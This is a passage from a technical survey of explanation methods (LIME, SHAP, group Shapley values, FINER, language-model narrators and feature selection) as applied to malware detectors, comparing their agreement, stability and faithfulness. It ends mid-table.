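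Chen and colleagues argue that this disagreement isn't a fatal flaw in SHAP, because the right rule depends on whether the user is asking about the model or the data. They also argue that credit for an unused feature can be useful. They trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index zero credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with features the model does use. They suggest that such credit could reveal a model's indirect reliance on a sensitive attribute that its designers deliberately left out, though they add that checking correlations directly would also work.

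A malware researcher could use conditional SHAP to check whether a detector uses a file's age as a shortcut. Removing the timestamp column doesn't guarantee that the detector ignores age, since compiler versions and header fields may also reveal it. If conditional SHAP still assigned substantial credit to the timestamp after its removal, the researcher would have a reason to investigate.

Chen and colleagues also show that training affects how widely credit is spread among correlated features. Their gene experiment compared the Lasso, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group, with the Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over the group. Interventional SHAP found more of the genes that truly mattered with the Elastic Net than with the Lasso. This worked about as well as applying conditional SHAP to the Lasso, and took seconds instead of six hours.

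The difference between interventional and conditional SHAP helps to reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity* (2024) states that if two strongly correlated features both predict the outcome, only one of them gets a high SHAP score. Mohseni and colleagues prove that redundant features get equal shares of the credit. The first result occurs when interventional SHAP explains a detector that relies on only one of the two features. Conditional SHAP produces the second result regardless of which feature the detector uses.

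Chen and colleagues' answer is the most useful of these for malware analysis. Under their answer, interventional SHAP is the better choice for explaining a verdict, despite the impossible inputs. It is also better for finding weaknesses an attacker could exploit. An attacker can add unused imports to a packed file without lowering the entropy of its compressed code. This could fool a detector that relies on imports but not one that relies on that entropy, so a maintainer needs to know which feature the detector relies on. Conditional SHAP can't show which if the two features are redundant in the data.

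Conditional SHAP is also less informative about malware in general than the phrase "true to the data" suggests. Chen and colleagues knew which genes caused the outcome in their gene experiment because they had simulated it. With a malware dataset, researchers can't be sure which features make a file malicious. If the malicious files are mostly old, conditional SHAP will credit features that correlate with age.

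### Collinearity in LIME

Strong linear correlation between features, called collinearity, is a familiar problem in regression. LIME fits a regression, so its coefficients can have the same problem, depending on how the altered copies of the program are made.

Suppose someone avoids impossible files by fitting the surrogate to real programs similar to the one being explained. In these programs, two entropy features always rise and fall together by the same amount, and the detector's score rises by 0.8 when both rise by one unit. The surrogate can reproduce this with coefficients of 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 2.0 and −1.2. All three pairs fit perfectly, so only the regression's penalty determines which one is chosen, as it does for features that LIME always switches off together.

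When features are nearly collinear, the best fit is unique but unstable. For two features with correlation ρ, the variance of each coefficient is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the correlation. This makes the variance about 5 times as large at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as large at 0.99. A new sample of programs could easily change which feature ranks higher, or turn a positive coefficient negative.

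LIME's table explainer avoids this by default because it redraws every column separately. Entropy and strings may be closely linked in real files but not in the altered copies, so the regression can separate their effects. Garreau and von Luxburg prove in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that unused features then get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves, for a simplified version of LIME, that the average coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's own. Like interventional SHAP, default LIME doesn't credit proxy features that the detector ignores, but it bases its explanation on files that couldn't exist.

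These guarantees are weaker for real detectors. They assume many samples, but LIME's default gives only about two per coefficient on EMBER-2018. Garreau and von Luxburg also found that LIME can give misleading explanations of tree-based models, which include LightGBM and XGBoost.

Correlation also affects what a coefficient means, even when LIME estimates it accurately. A coefficient describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay the same. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) calls this unrealistic when groups of features change together. For instance, the coefficient for entropy doesn't show how the score would change if someone unpacked the file, because unpacking would also change the strings, sections and imports. *bLIMEy* (2019), which examines how to build surrogate explanations, recommends using a linear surrogate to measure feature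 importance only if the features are "reasonably" independent, which EMBER's features are not.

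## Whether explanations agree, repeat and match the model

Correlated features are one reason LIME and SHAP can explain the same verdict differently. Researchers can't easily tell which is right because they have no correct explanation to compare them with. Fan and colleagues point out that even expert analysts can't identify every malicious behaviour in a sample. Researchers therefore test what they can measure, such as whether two methods list the same features, whether one method gives the same list when run twice, and whether changing the listed features changes the verdict.

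### Five methods on the same apps

Fan et al. and Warnecke et al. independently ran the first tests of this kind on malware detectors at about the same time. Fan et al. used five collections of Android malware, with 1,260 to 9,133 apps each, and mixed each collection with 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They described every app by 295 features: 259 function calls, 33 permissions and 3 intents. They trained random forests to detect malware, with F1 scores between 0.96 and 0.98, and others to sort the malware into families.

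LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, Anchor and LORE were used to explain the verdicts. The last two produce if-then rules. Anchor looks for conditions under which the verdict almost always stays the same, even when the other features change. LORE trains a small decision tree on altered copies of the app and extracts a rule from the tree.

To compare two explanations, Fan and colleagues take the top k features of each, A and B, and calculate

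similarity = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The result is 1 if the lists contain the same features and 0 if they have none in common. For one app that the forest labelled malicious, LIME and SHAP gave these lists:

| Rank | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | getSubscriberId (0.0234) | READ_SMS (−0.0854) |
| 2 | BOOT_COMPLETED (0.0181) | CHANGE_WIFI_STATE (0.0351) |
| 3 | getDeviceId (0.0133) | SEND_SMS (−0.0296) |
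| 4 | READ_SMS (0.0110) | getLine1Number (0.0261) |
| 5 | addView (−0.0109) | getLastKnownLocation (−0.0247) |

The LIME and SHAP lists share only READ_SMS, so their similarity is 2 × 1 / (5 + 5) = 0.2. The measure ignores signs, so it counts READ_SMS as agreement even though the feature counts towards malware in LIME's list and against it in SHAP's.

The opposite signs might come from reading the wrong set of SHAP values. For a two-class detector, SHAP can return one set for "malicious" and another for "benign", with all the signs reversed, and the two are easily confused. Reversing SHAP's signs would resolve the contradiction over READ_SMS, but the lists would still have only one feature in common.

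The similarity averaged over all five methods stayed below 0.3 on every dataset, for every list length from 1 to 20. Two lists of five features drawn at random from 295 would score about 0.02, so the methods agree more than chance would predict. The average includes methods whose own lists barely match from one run to the next, so it doesn't show how closely LIME and SHAP agree with each other. Having only 295 features, a small set compared with EMBER's or Drebin's, did not make the methods agree.

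Agreement was much better in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), which concerns malicious circuits hidden in chip designs. LIME and SHAP ranked the same three features highest for both XGBoost and a random forest. However, the rankings include only five features, and two top-three lists drawn at random from five features share 60% of their entries on average and match completely one time in ten. Four lists are unlikely to match by chance, but overlap scores rise automatically as the number of features falls. A detector with few features can therefore score better on agreement even if its explanations are no more accurate.

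### Repeating the explanation

Fan and colleagues measured stability by training four nearly identical random forests, with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees. They explained each forest's classification of the same app, then averaged the similarity over the six pairs of feature lists. LIME and SHAP both scored around 0.85 in several settings, while LEMNA averaged below 0.4. When the lists had ten features, two LEMNA lists typically shared fewer than three.

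LORE was also unstable. For one app from the GoldDream family, its rule for the 99-tree forest included the condition that the app does not call sendTextMessage, while its rule for the 100-tree forest included the condition that it does. One of the two rules must therefore misdescribe the app.

In what should be an easier test, Warnecke and colleagues left the detector unchanged, ran each method three times and measured the share of top-ten features that two runs had in common. On a neural network with Drebin's features, the average was 0.48 for LIME and 0.26 for SHAP. On a network that detects malicious PDF files from 135 features, the averages were 0.45 for LIME and 0.41 for SHAP.

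These scores are far below Fan and colleagues' 0.85, even though the detector didn't change between runs. The two teams used different detectors and features, and Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME only 500 altered copies, a tenth of the library's default. Warnecke's team used KernelSHAP, so their results are weak evidence about TreeSHAP, which does no random sampling.

LIME was no more stable with 135 features than with Drebin's half a million. In this experiment it only switched off features that were present, so even with the larger set it had only about 48 coefficients to estimate for an average Drebin app.

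Stability scores also depend on the measure. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) runs the same explainer ten times and averages the Pearson correlation between the results. Correlation accounts for the signs and sizes of the attributions, unlike top-k overlap. If two attributions are much larger than the rest, the correlation can be close to 1 even when the other eight features in the top ten change from run to run.

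### When equally good detectors differ

Some explanation methods for neural networks involve no randomness. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank input, moves in small steps towards the real one, and adds up how strongly the network's output responds to each feature along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network's layers to the features. Both gave identical results in every run Warnecke and colleagues tried.

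Even these methods can give different explanations for detectors that behave alike. Warnecke and colleagues trained new networks to imitate the Drebin and PDF detectors and explained the originals and the copies with LRP. About 70% of the top ten features matched for Drebin and about 55% for the PDF detector. Since LRP involves no sampling, the differences came from the networks. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on models that perform equally well, reports that such models often produce conflicting attributions. Retraining a detector can therefore change its explanations without changing its accuracy.

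*Explainable AI in Android Malware Detection* (Yu, 2024) compared explanations across four types of model: a support vector machine, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network. Yu trained them on 4,800 apps, half of them malicious, using 200 features. The consistency rate measures agreement between the models' lists of features. It is the share of models that list a feature, averaged over every feature that at least one model lists. For example, if two models' lists are {a, b, c} and {b, c, f}, the shares for a, b, c and f are ½, 1, 1 and ½, so the rate is 0.75.

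With four models, the rate can't fall below 25%, even if their lists have nothing in common. A rate of 70% means that four lists of ten contain about 14 different features. Yu obtained these results:

| Method | Setting | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Euclidean distance | 57–61% |
| LIME | Manhattan distance | 67–70% |
| SHAP | 2,000 samples | 51–52% |
| SHAP | 30,000 samples | 68% |

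Yu names LIME as the most consistent method, but the best scores for LIME and SHAP are less than two percentage points apart. Changing LIME's distance measure made a much bigger difference. SHAP's scores rose with the number of samples, so part of the apparent disagreement between models was sampling noise. Yu treats 100% agreement as the ideal, which is questionable because the four models may rely on different features. An explainer that listed the same features for all four could be wrong about some of them.

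For Windows malware, *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) reports that its best explainers were reasonably stable on 1,117 BODMAS files and about 1,500 other programs. Its detector takes as input a graph of how control passes between blocks of code, so the result doesn't apply to detectors that use EMBER's feature table.

### Whether similar programs get similar explanations

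Li and Gadyatskaya argue that consistent explanations matter especially for malware, because analysts assign programs to families by similarity. If two programs in the same family get very different explanations, an analyst could fail to see that the programs are related.

Fan and colleagues call this property robustness. For each app, they take the average similarity of its explanation to those of apps that the forest put in the same family, and subtract the average similarity to those of apps in other families. These are the results for 36 families, using the top five features:

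| Method | Same family | Other families | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| SHAP | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Anchor | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| LORE | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| LEMNA | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

On average, LIME's lists for two apps of the same family shared about four of their five features. SHAP's robustness ranged from 0.10 for the Youmi family to 0.88 for Mobiletx.

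Fan and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is robust enough. But a perfect score of 1 would require families to share no explanatory features, and apps in many families send text messages or read the phone's identity. A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is good either. Apps in a family tend to contain the same features, so a program that listed an app's rarest features without querying the detector might also score well.

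### Removing the listed features

A more direct check is to remove the k features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the detector's score for its original verdict falls. Warnecke and colleagues repeat this for larger values of k and call the resulting score descriptive accuracy.

The earlier example of an app with four features, which the detector scored at 0.90, illustrates this. Under one ranking below, the features are removed in the order SEND_SMS, BOOT_COMPLETED, telephony and INTERNET. Under the other, they are removed in the reverse order.

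| Features removed | Score, SEND_SMS first | Score, INTERNET first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.49 |

The first ranking makes the score fall sooner, so it has the lower average and passes as the better explanation. Warnecke and colleagues summarise each method with the area under this curve, where lower is again better:

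| Detector | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, Drebin's features | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| PDF, 135 features | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Android, raw instructions | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

SHAP did worst of the six methods on the first two detectors. For one benign app, it gave every feature an attribution of zero. Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients or LRP, and LIME for anyone who can't see inside the network. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) also found in *SoK* that methods such as Integrated Gradients identified relevant features better than LIME and SHAP. This advice is less useful for LightGBM or XGBoost detectors, because decision trees have no gradients.

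Fan and colleagues call their version of the test effectiveness. They change the values of the top k features, for instance from 1 to 0, and count how often the predicted label changes. LIME scored highest in both detection and family identification. On the smallest dataset, changing LIME's top five features changed 71% of the predicted labels, and changing more features raised that share.

LIME may have an unfair advantage in this test, because it estimates the effect of changing features, which is what the test measures. Ranking features by the absolute size of their values can also put a method at a disadvantage. Three of SHAP's five features for the app above have negative values. If those values are right, changing the three features would make the app look more malicious, which can't overturn a verdict of "malicious".

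### Why deletion tests can mislead

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that deleting random words can lower a network's predicted probability more than deleting the words an explanation ranks highest. In one example, a network gave a piece of code a 100% probability of being vulnerable. Removing the 20% of words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the probability to 28%, and a second gradient method did equally well. Removing a random 20% lowered it to 12%, so this test would rate the random list above both explanations.

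They suspect that deletion produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the score falls because the input is strange, not because it has lost the decisive features. When they checked this on photographs, a detector for unusual inputs flagged 10% of the ordinary test images but 64% of the images after deletion. Mohseni and colleagues describe the same kind of problem for SHAP, whose calculation relies on files that could not exist. If both the explanation and the test use unrealistic inputs, an explanation can pass the test even if it is right only about those inputs.

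Removing random features from a malicious app often makes it look benign, so deleting a random list can lower its score too. He and colleagues found that random deletion did well on the Android detector that reads raw instructions, though the problem was milder than with images. Any deletion test needs a random list for comparison, but Fan and colleagues compared their five methods only with one another.

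The test can also fail a correct explanation. Suppose a detector flags any app that has either the SEND_SMS permission or a call to sendTextMessage, and one app has both. Removing only one of these features doesn't change the verdict, even though the verdict depends entirely on the two of them.

### Planting a known reason

He and colleagues instead train the detector so that they already know the reason for some of its decisions. They add an artificial pattern, called a trigger, to some malicious training examples and label these benign, so the network learns to call anything with the trigger benign. This is known as a backdoor. For the Android detector, the trigger was 20 do-nothing instructions at the end of an app. For the PDF detector, it was four of the 135 features in a combination that never occurred in the original files.

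Two of their three tests use the trigger:

1. Save copies of the network while it learns the trigger. As the probability of the planted label rises, a faithful explanation should include more of the trigger among its top features.
2. Take the finished network and add the trigger to an input piece by piece, from 10% to 100%. The explanation should again follow the probability.

The third test, which doesn't use a trigger, checks whether the top features change most at the stages of training when the network's error changes most. Each test's score is the correlation between the two trends it compares. The inputs are realistic for these networks because the training data included examples with the trigger.

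On the Android detector, gradient-based methods generally did better than LIME and KernelSHAP, which supports Warnecke and colleagues' ranking. The PDF results fit that ranking less well, because Integrated Gradients performed poorly while plain gradients averaged 0.66. The two methods practically tied for first place in Warnecke and colleagues' deletion test on a very similar PDF detector. A faithfulness score can therefore depend on the test as well as the method.

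The trend tests also have a weakness, because a correlation ignores the overall level. An explanation whose coverage of the trigger rises from 1% to 5% in step with the probability could score close to 1, even though it misses almost the whole trigger. He and colleagues tested only neural networks. To check a deployed detector, someone would have to train a version with a backdoor, and good explanations of that version don't guarantee good explanations of the original.

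### Stable explanations that are wrong

A method can give the same explanation every time and still be wrong about the malware detector. Fan and colleagues give the example of an edge detector, a program that highlights sharp outlines in a photograph. As an explanation of an image classifier, it would be completely stable because its output doesn't depend on the classifier. Similarly, an analyst can make LIME repeat exactly by fixing the seed of its random number generator. This leaves the coefficients as inaccurate as before but removes the variation between runs that made the inaccuracy visible.

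He and colleagues found that LIME and Anchor were stable on images but scored low on faithfulness. *Extending XReason* (2025) gives an example from security, comparing SHAP and LIME with a formal method on a model that detects network attacks. The formal method proves that a minimal set of features is enough to fix the prediction. When run twice, SHAP gave identical results every time and LIME never did. Yet both matched the formal explanations poorly, with average rank correlations of 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME.

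These low correlations don't prove that SHAP and LIME were wrong. Several different minimal sets may each be enough to determine a prediction, and the comparison treats all the features in the chosen set as tied for first, so a ranking without ties can't match it perfectly. But the perfectly repeatable method matched the chosen sets no more closely than the unrepeatable one did.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model's builder can also deliberately make LIME and SHAP give wrong explanations of the model.

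Instability is easier to interpret than stability, because two contradictory lists for the same file can't both be right. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), a system for finding malware in memory recordings, treats unstable explanations as a warning and handles a file differently if its prediction depends on them, even when the detector's confidence score is high. This works only if the instability comes from the file. If LIME draws too few samples, almost every file will look doubtful, so the operator should first check whether the warnings disappear when LIME draws more.

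## Shortening the explanation of a large model

A full SHAP explanation of one verdict from a detector that uses the EMBER-2018 features contains 2,381 attributions, too many for a person to read even if every one is accurate. Without changing the detector, a designer can show only the largest attributions, combine those of related features, or turn the attributions into sentences.

### The top-k list

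A top-k list contains the k features with the largest attributions, usually by absolute value. The choice of k affects only what the analyst sees, whereas LIME's K limits how many features the surrogate uses. The omitted features still contribute to the score, and their combined contribution can be large even if each one contributes almost nothing.

Suppose SHAP explains a LightGBM detector's score for one file in log-odds, starting from a base value of 0, and the analyst sees the top ten features:

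| | Towards malware | Towards benign | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten listed features | +2.3 | −0.4 | +1.9 |
| Other 2,371 features | +1.5 | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| All features | +3.8 | −3.1 | +0.7 |

The attributions of the listed features add up to +1.9, which would mean an 87% probability of malware, but the detector's actual total is +0.7, or 67%. If the detector flags only files above 80%, it did not flag this one, and an analyst who saw only the list could not tell why. A longer list might not help much, because the omitted attributions average only −0.0005.

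A remainder bar adds one row to the list, such as "2,371 other features, −1.2", so that the rows add up to the detector's score again. The SHAP library's waterfall plot includes this bar by default, but copying only the named features into an alert leaves it out.

The remainder bar shows only the net contribution of the other features. It would also be −1.2 if they contributed +0.1 and −1.3 instead of +1.5 and −2.7. Separate totals for malware and benign, +3.8 and −3.1, show that this score is a small difference between two large sums. The analyst can also use them to calculate how much of the explanation the list covers. The ten listed features account for 2.7 of the 6.9 units of attribution, or 39%.

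### Grouping related features

Grouping can make an explanation short without leaving out any of the score. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, treat each group of features as a single player in the Shapley calculation. With g groups, the value of group G is

φ_G = Σ [|T|! (g − |T| − 1)! / g!] · [v(T ∪ G) − v(T)], over all sets T of the other groups

This is the ordinary Shapley formula with groups in place of features, so |T| counts groups and the results still add up to the score.

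Grouping also makes the calculation much smaller. EMBER-2018's nine feature groups can form only 512 sets, so an exact interventional calculation with 100 background files needs 51,200 detector scores, compared with 681,000 for KernelSHAP's estimate of the single-feature values.

The other benefit is that grouping can repair split credit. In the earlier packing example, conditional SHAP divided a rise of 0.8 among eight redundant features, so each ranked below a missing digital signature at 0.15. Suppose those eight features lie in five EMBER groups: byte entropy, byte histogram, strings, sections and imports. The credit then depends on the choice of players:

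| Players | Players that reveal the packing | Credit for each | Missing signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 8 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| EMBER's own groups | 5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Entropy, histogram and strings merged | 3 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Sections and imports merged with them | 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Merging entropy, histogram and strings is a natural choice because Mohseni and colleagues found that these groups cluster together. With this merge, packing ranks clearly ahead of the signature, but sections and imports still receive two thirds of the credit. Only the last grouping recovers the full 0.8, and it combines 2,151 of the 2,381 columns into one player.

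Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by type or by how strongly they depend on one another. They add that there is no gold standard for grouping, and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may be informative. Using several groupings is sensible for malware, since the ranking in the table changes with the grouping even though the file and the detector stay the same.

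As a shortcut, many systems add up the single-feature SHAP values in each group, but the sum can differ from the group's own Shapley value. If five of the eight packing features belong to the merged entropy, histogram and string group, their SHAP values sum to 0.50, while the group's Shapley value is 0.27. The sum is larger because this group has more redundant columns than the sections or imports group. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. EMBER's groups are not independent, and a boosted tree can test features from several groups along one path.

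Gravereaux and Islam (2025), in *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation*, used the shortcut on EMBER-2018. They explained a LightGBM detector with TreeSHAP and added up the values by group. These were the five largest groups for one malicious file:

| Group | Towards malware | Towards benign | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | +9.18 | −0.92 | +8.26 |
| Byte histogram | +4.06 | −0.74 | +3.32 |
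| Byte-entropy histogram | +2.68 | −0.44 | +2.24 |
| Data directories | +1.59 | −0.02 | +1.57 |
| Header | +1.47 | −0.11 | +1.36 |

The separate totals are more informative than a list of net values. But Gravereaux and Islam ranked the groups by the size of the net value, so a group with totals of +5 and −5, which net to zero, would drop off the list. The top three are also the closely linked groups, so an analyst shouldn't count them as three independent reasons.

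Grouping loses the detail that a reverse engineer needs most. A large total for the strings group could come from one suspicious web address or from the general mix of characters. Jullum and colleagues warn that grouping can hide individual features of interest. An interface could let the analyst open a group and see its largest features, but this would help less with imports, whose hashed columns have no names.

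### From instructions to functions

For some detectors, a short list of features is useless because each feature means so little on its own. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) used LIME to explain an Android detector that reads an app as a sequence of opcodes, the basic instructions in its compiled code. The detector classified one app as malware with 100% confidence. LIME's top ten opcodes were scattered through a sequence of 28,245, and an analyst could learn almost nothing from them about what the app did.

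FINER explains the verdict in terms of functions, the blocks of code that programmers write to do particular jobs:

1. Split the program into functions.
2. Apply several explanation methods. LIME, LEMNA and Shapley methods replace whole functions with material from benign programs instead of altering single opcodes. For gradient methods, add up the absolute attributions of the opcodes in each function.
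3. For each method, replace its top k functions and measure how far the malware score falls.
4. Average the methods' results, giving more weight to those that produced a larger fall, and show the top k functions.

Here k is the number of functions an analyst is willing to read. A list of functions suits reverse engineers, who can go straight to one and examine its code. Step 2 loses the signs by taking absolute values, so a function whose opcodes push the prediction strongly in both directions can rank high even if their effects cancel out.

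He et al. tested FINER on detectors for Android malware, Windows malware and vulnerable code. Combining the methods improved faithfulness by 10% to 17% over the baseline. They measured faithfulness by the same kind of score drop that set the weights in step 3, which gave the combination an advantage.

FINER can also retrain the detector so that its verdict changes when someone replaces the highest-ranked parts of a malicious program. This raised the detectors' interpretability scores by 21% to 82% without reducing accuracy, but the scores again measured the behavior that the training had rewarded. The analyst also gets an explanation of the retrained detector rather than the original, although FINER's function-level explanation works without retraining.

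The method requires features that have a location in the code. An EMBER histogram column counts one byte value across the whole file, so it can't be assigned to a particular function.

### Turning features into behaviours

XMal, the Android detector that reports its own feature weights, turns its highest-weighted features into a description of the app's behaviour. In *Why an Android App is Classified as Malware?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained it on 158 permissions and function calls, chosen from 2,114. The weights come from an attention layer inside the network, so this isn't a post-hoc explanation of a large model. However, the step that turns features into a description could also use a list from SHAP or LIME.

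XMal uses fixed rules to translate features into a description. It takes the six highest-weighted features that the app contains and looks each one up in a table based on Android's documentation. It then merges similar entries, puts them in a set order and matches them against a list of ten basic malicious behaviours. For an app from the Adrd family, the six features became three entries: internet access, collection of identity numbers and location, and activation at startup. The final description was that the app starts when the phone does, collects information and sends it to a remote server.

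Wu and colleagues compared the descriptions with expert reports. They split each text into simple statements and calculated an F1 score, which falls if the description misses a statement or adds one. For the Adrd app, XMal's description included five of the expert's six statements and added none, for a score of 0.91. In a trial on 50 apps, the average score rose from 0.45 with one feature to 0.92 with six, then fell to 0.58 with ten.

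With six features, the average score over 170 malicious apps was 0.80, but the FakeInstaller family scored only 0.33. Most apps in that family have no more than two malicious behaviours, so six features produced too many statements. Some of the extra statements may still be true. The researchers inspected one FakeInstaller app by hand and found that it did collect information and keep running in the background, although the expert report mentioned neither behaviour.

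In 2024, Li and Gadyatskaya found no other malware study that measured how well explanations matched a human-made ground truth. But the expert reports describe the apps, not the detector's reasons, so a description can match a report perfectly even if the detector relied on something else. Wu and colleagues also asked people to rate the match between descriptions and reports, and the 30 valid responses averaged 3.7 out of 5. The raters could see the expert's answer, so the survey doesn't show whether the descriptions would help someone analyse an unknown app.

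The rules can also add a claim that the features don't support. One app, xunbaikew1, sent a download link to everyone in the phone's contacts. XMal's explanation, based on the SEND_SMS permission, was that the app sent messages to premium-rate numbers. The permission shows only that an app can send texts, so the claim about premium-rate numbers came from the rule.

### Language models as narrators

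A language model can write more varied text than fixed rules can, but what it adds is harder to predict. Gravereaux and Islam trained TinyLlama, a small language model, to turn the top five EMBER groups into an explanation. They compared its explanations of 50 files with reference explanations built from SHAP values. On scales with a maximum of 1, the fully trained version scored 0.017 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, and 0.75 on semantic similarity.

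Neither score measures whether the statements are true. A text that gives the wrong direction for a feature could still score well, because "raised the malware score" and "lowered the malware score" share most of their words and concern the same subject. One sample text, explaining a file with a malware probability of practically zero, stated that two sections had high entropy, "indicating secrecy", an interpretation that no SHAP value contains. It also listed one header column as raising the malware score, then claimed that the column's low entropy might indicate clean content, although EMBER's header columns don't record entropy.

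Ali gave small language models up to 15 top features from SHAP or LIME, along with a reference table of what high or low values usually mean. The table helps with wording, but it also supplies general reasons for suspicion that the detector may not have used. To check the 96 resulting texts, Ali counted how many of the top five feature names appeared in each. On average, 51% appeared in texts for analysts and 0% in texts for managers and ordinary users, which used plain language. Ali didn't test the texts on readers.

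Counting the feature names in a text doesn't catch errors about those features. The text that described missing relocations and debugging information as present would get credit for covering both features because it named them.

Language models make similar mistakes outside malware research. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, asked five models to explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education from the top three SHAP values. Certain feature values led the models to make plausible but false statements. Similarly, if a packed program's high entropy lowered its malware score, a language model might still give the entropy as a reason for suspicion, because high entropy usually sounds suspicious.

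Software can catch some of these errors. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a second language model to extract each feature's rank and sign from the text, then compares them with the SHAP values. In the paper's tests, this check flagged every text with deliberately scrambled information. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts meant to be correct, but 7 of those 8 contained mistakes or ambiguous wording.

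*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) also checks feature values and sends corrections back for a rewrite. Such a check might still miss the error about relocations, because the quoted value, 0.00, was correct and only its interpretation was wrong. It would also miss "indicating secrecy", which is not a rank, sign or value.

Another safeguard is to make every claim traceable. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding bank accounts used to move stolen money. The system gives a language model the ten largest of 280 SHAP values, and the model must name the features behind each warning sign so that an investigator can look them up. The text can still have the top-k problem, since the other 270 values may add up to a large amount in the opposite direction.

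### What the analyst can check

The methods differ most in how easily a reader can notice what is missing:

| Method | What it keeps | What it hides | How the reader can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k list | names and exact attributions of k features | the combined effect of the rest | a remainder bar and separate totals |
| Feature groups | the whole score | which features matter, and cancellation within a group | separate totals and a list of each group's members |
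| Text | a possible meaning for the features | sizes, and where the attributions end and added claims begin | only by comparing the text with the attributions |

For an EMBER detector, group totals are the best starting point because they cover the whole score without listing hundreds of unnamed columns. The largest named features in each group can then help the analyst find something in the file. For a Drebin-style detector, a top-k list with a remainder bar may be enough, since an app has only about 48 active features and most have readable names.

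Text is useful for labeling these attributions, but replacing them with text is risky. An analyst who sees both can notice that relocations have a value of zero. The managers and ordinary users in Ali's system received no feature names, so they had nothing to compare the text with.

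## Training the detector on a small set of features

A designer can train the detector on a small subset of features, such as 100 of 2,381 columns, so that 100 attributions account for its whole score. Top-k lists, group totals and written summaries, by contrast, don't change the detector.

Many researchers choose the subset by hand, using domain knowledge or the results of an earlier study. The survey *On building machine learning pipelines for Android malware detection* (2023) found this in more than 40% of the Android papers it covers. The alternative is to select features based on the training data.

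### How the selection methods work

A mutual information filter scores each feature by how much it reveals about the label:

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) · log [P(x,y) / (P(x) · P(y))], over all values x of the feature and y of the label

The designer keeps every feature whose score exceeds a threshold. Take a made-up collection of 500 malicious and 500 benign apps:

| Feature | Malicious apps with it | Benign apps with it | Mutual information | SigPID's rate |
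|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS | 200 | 20 | 0.106 | 0.82 |
| INTERNET | 475 | 450 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| A rare call | 5 | 0 | 0.003 | 1.00 |

With natural logarithms, the highest possible score here is 0.69. A threshold of 0.01 keeps only SEND_SMS. The rare call is a perfect sign of malware, but the filter drops it because it helps with only five apps. An analyst studying the family that makes this call would probably want to keep it.

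The last column uses a formula from *SigPID* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2016), a system that detects Android malware from permissions. The rate is the malicious count minus the benign count, divided by their sum, so it doesn't reflect how common a permission is. One permission got the lowest possible rate, −1, although only one of 310,926 benign apps requested it. Sun and colleagues therefore removed rare permissions in a separate step.

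A mutual information filter takes little compute because it doesn't require training a detector. But it scores each feature alone, so it misses features that are informative only in combination, and it gives two identical features the same score and keeps both.

Recursive elimination judges features together:

1. Train a model that gives each feature a weight, such as a linear support vector machine.
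2. Remove the feature whose weight is closest to zero.
3. Train the model again on the remaining features, and repeat.
4. Compare the detector's accuracy at different sizes and choose one.

*A Comparative Analysis of Android Malware* (2019) applied this method to permissions and got its best result with 82 of them. Adding more did not help.

The lasso selects features while it fits the model. It minimises

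prediction error + λ · Σ |wⱼ|, over all features j

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j and λ sets the price of using weights at all. A feature that doesn't reduce the error enough to pay for its weight gets a weight of exactly zero. The designer keeps the features with nonzero weights and can then train any kind of detector on them. A larger λ leaves fewer features.

The remaining approach is to train a detector on all the features, rank them by importance, and retrain on the top k. The importance can be the average absolute SHAP value or, for trees, the gain, which is the total reduction in training error from tests on a feature. *CAFE-GB* used gain. It cut the training data into overlapping chunks of 15,000 programs, trained LightGBM on each chunk, and added up each feature's gain over the chunks.

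A ranking by SHAP values also depends on the SHAP mode. Conditional SHAP gives each of m redundant features 1/m of their shared credit. If the group is large, all of its features could fall below the cut-off, and the new detector would lose the information they carry.

### Why correlated features swap places

Suppose features A and B have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and a designer fits a lasso with squared error and λ = 0.20 to two samples of the same software:

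| | Correlation of A with the label | Correlation of B with the label | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0 |
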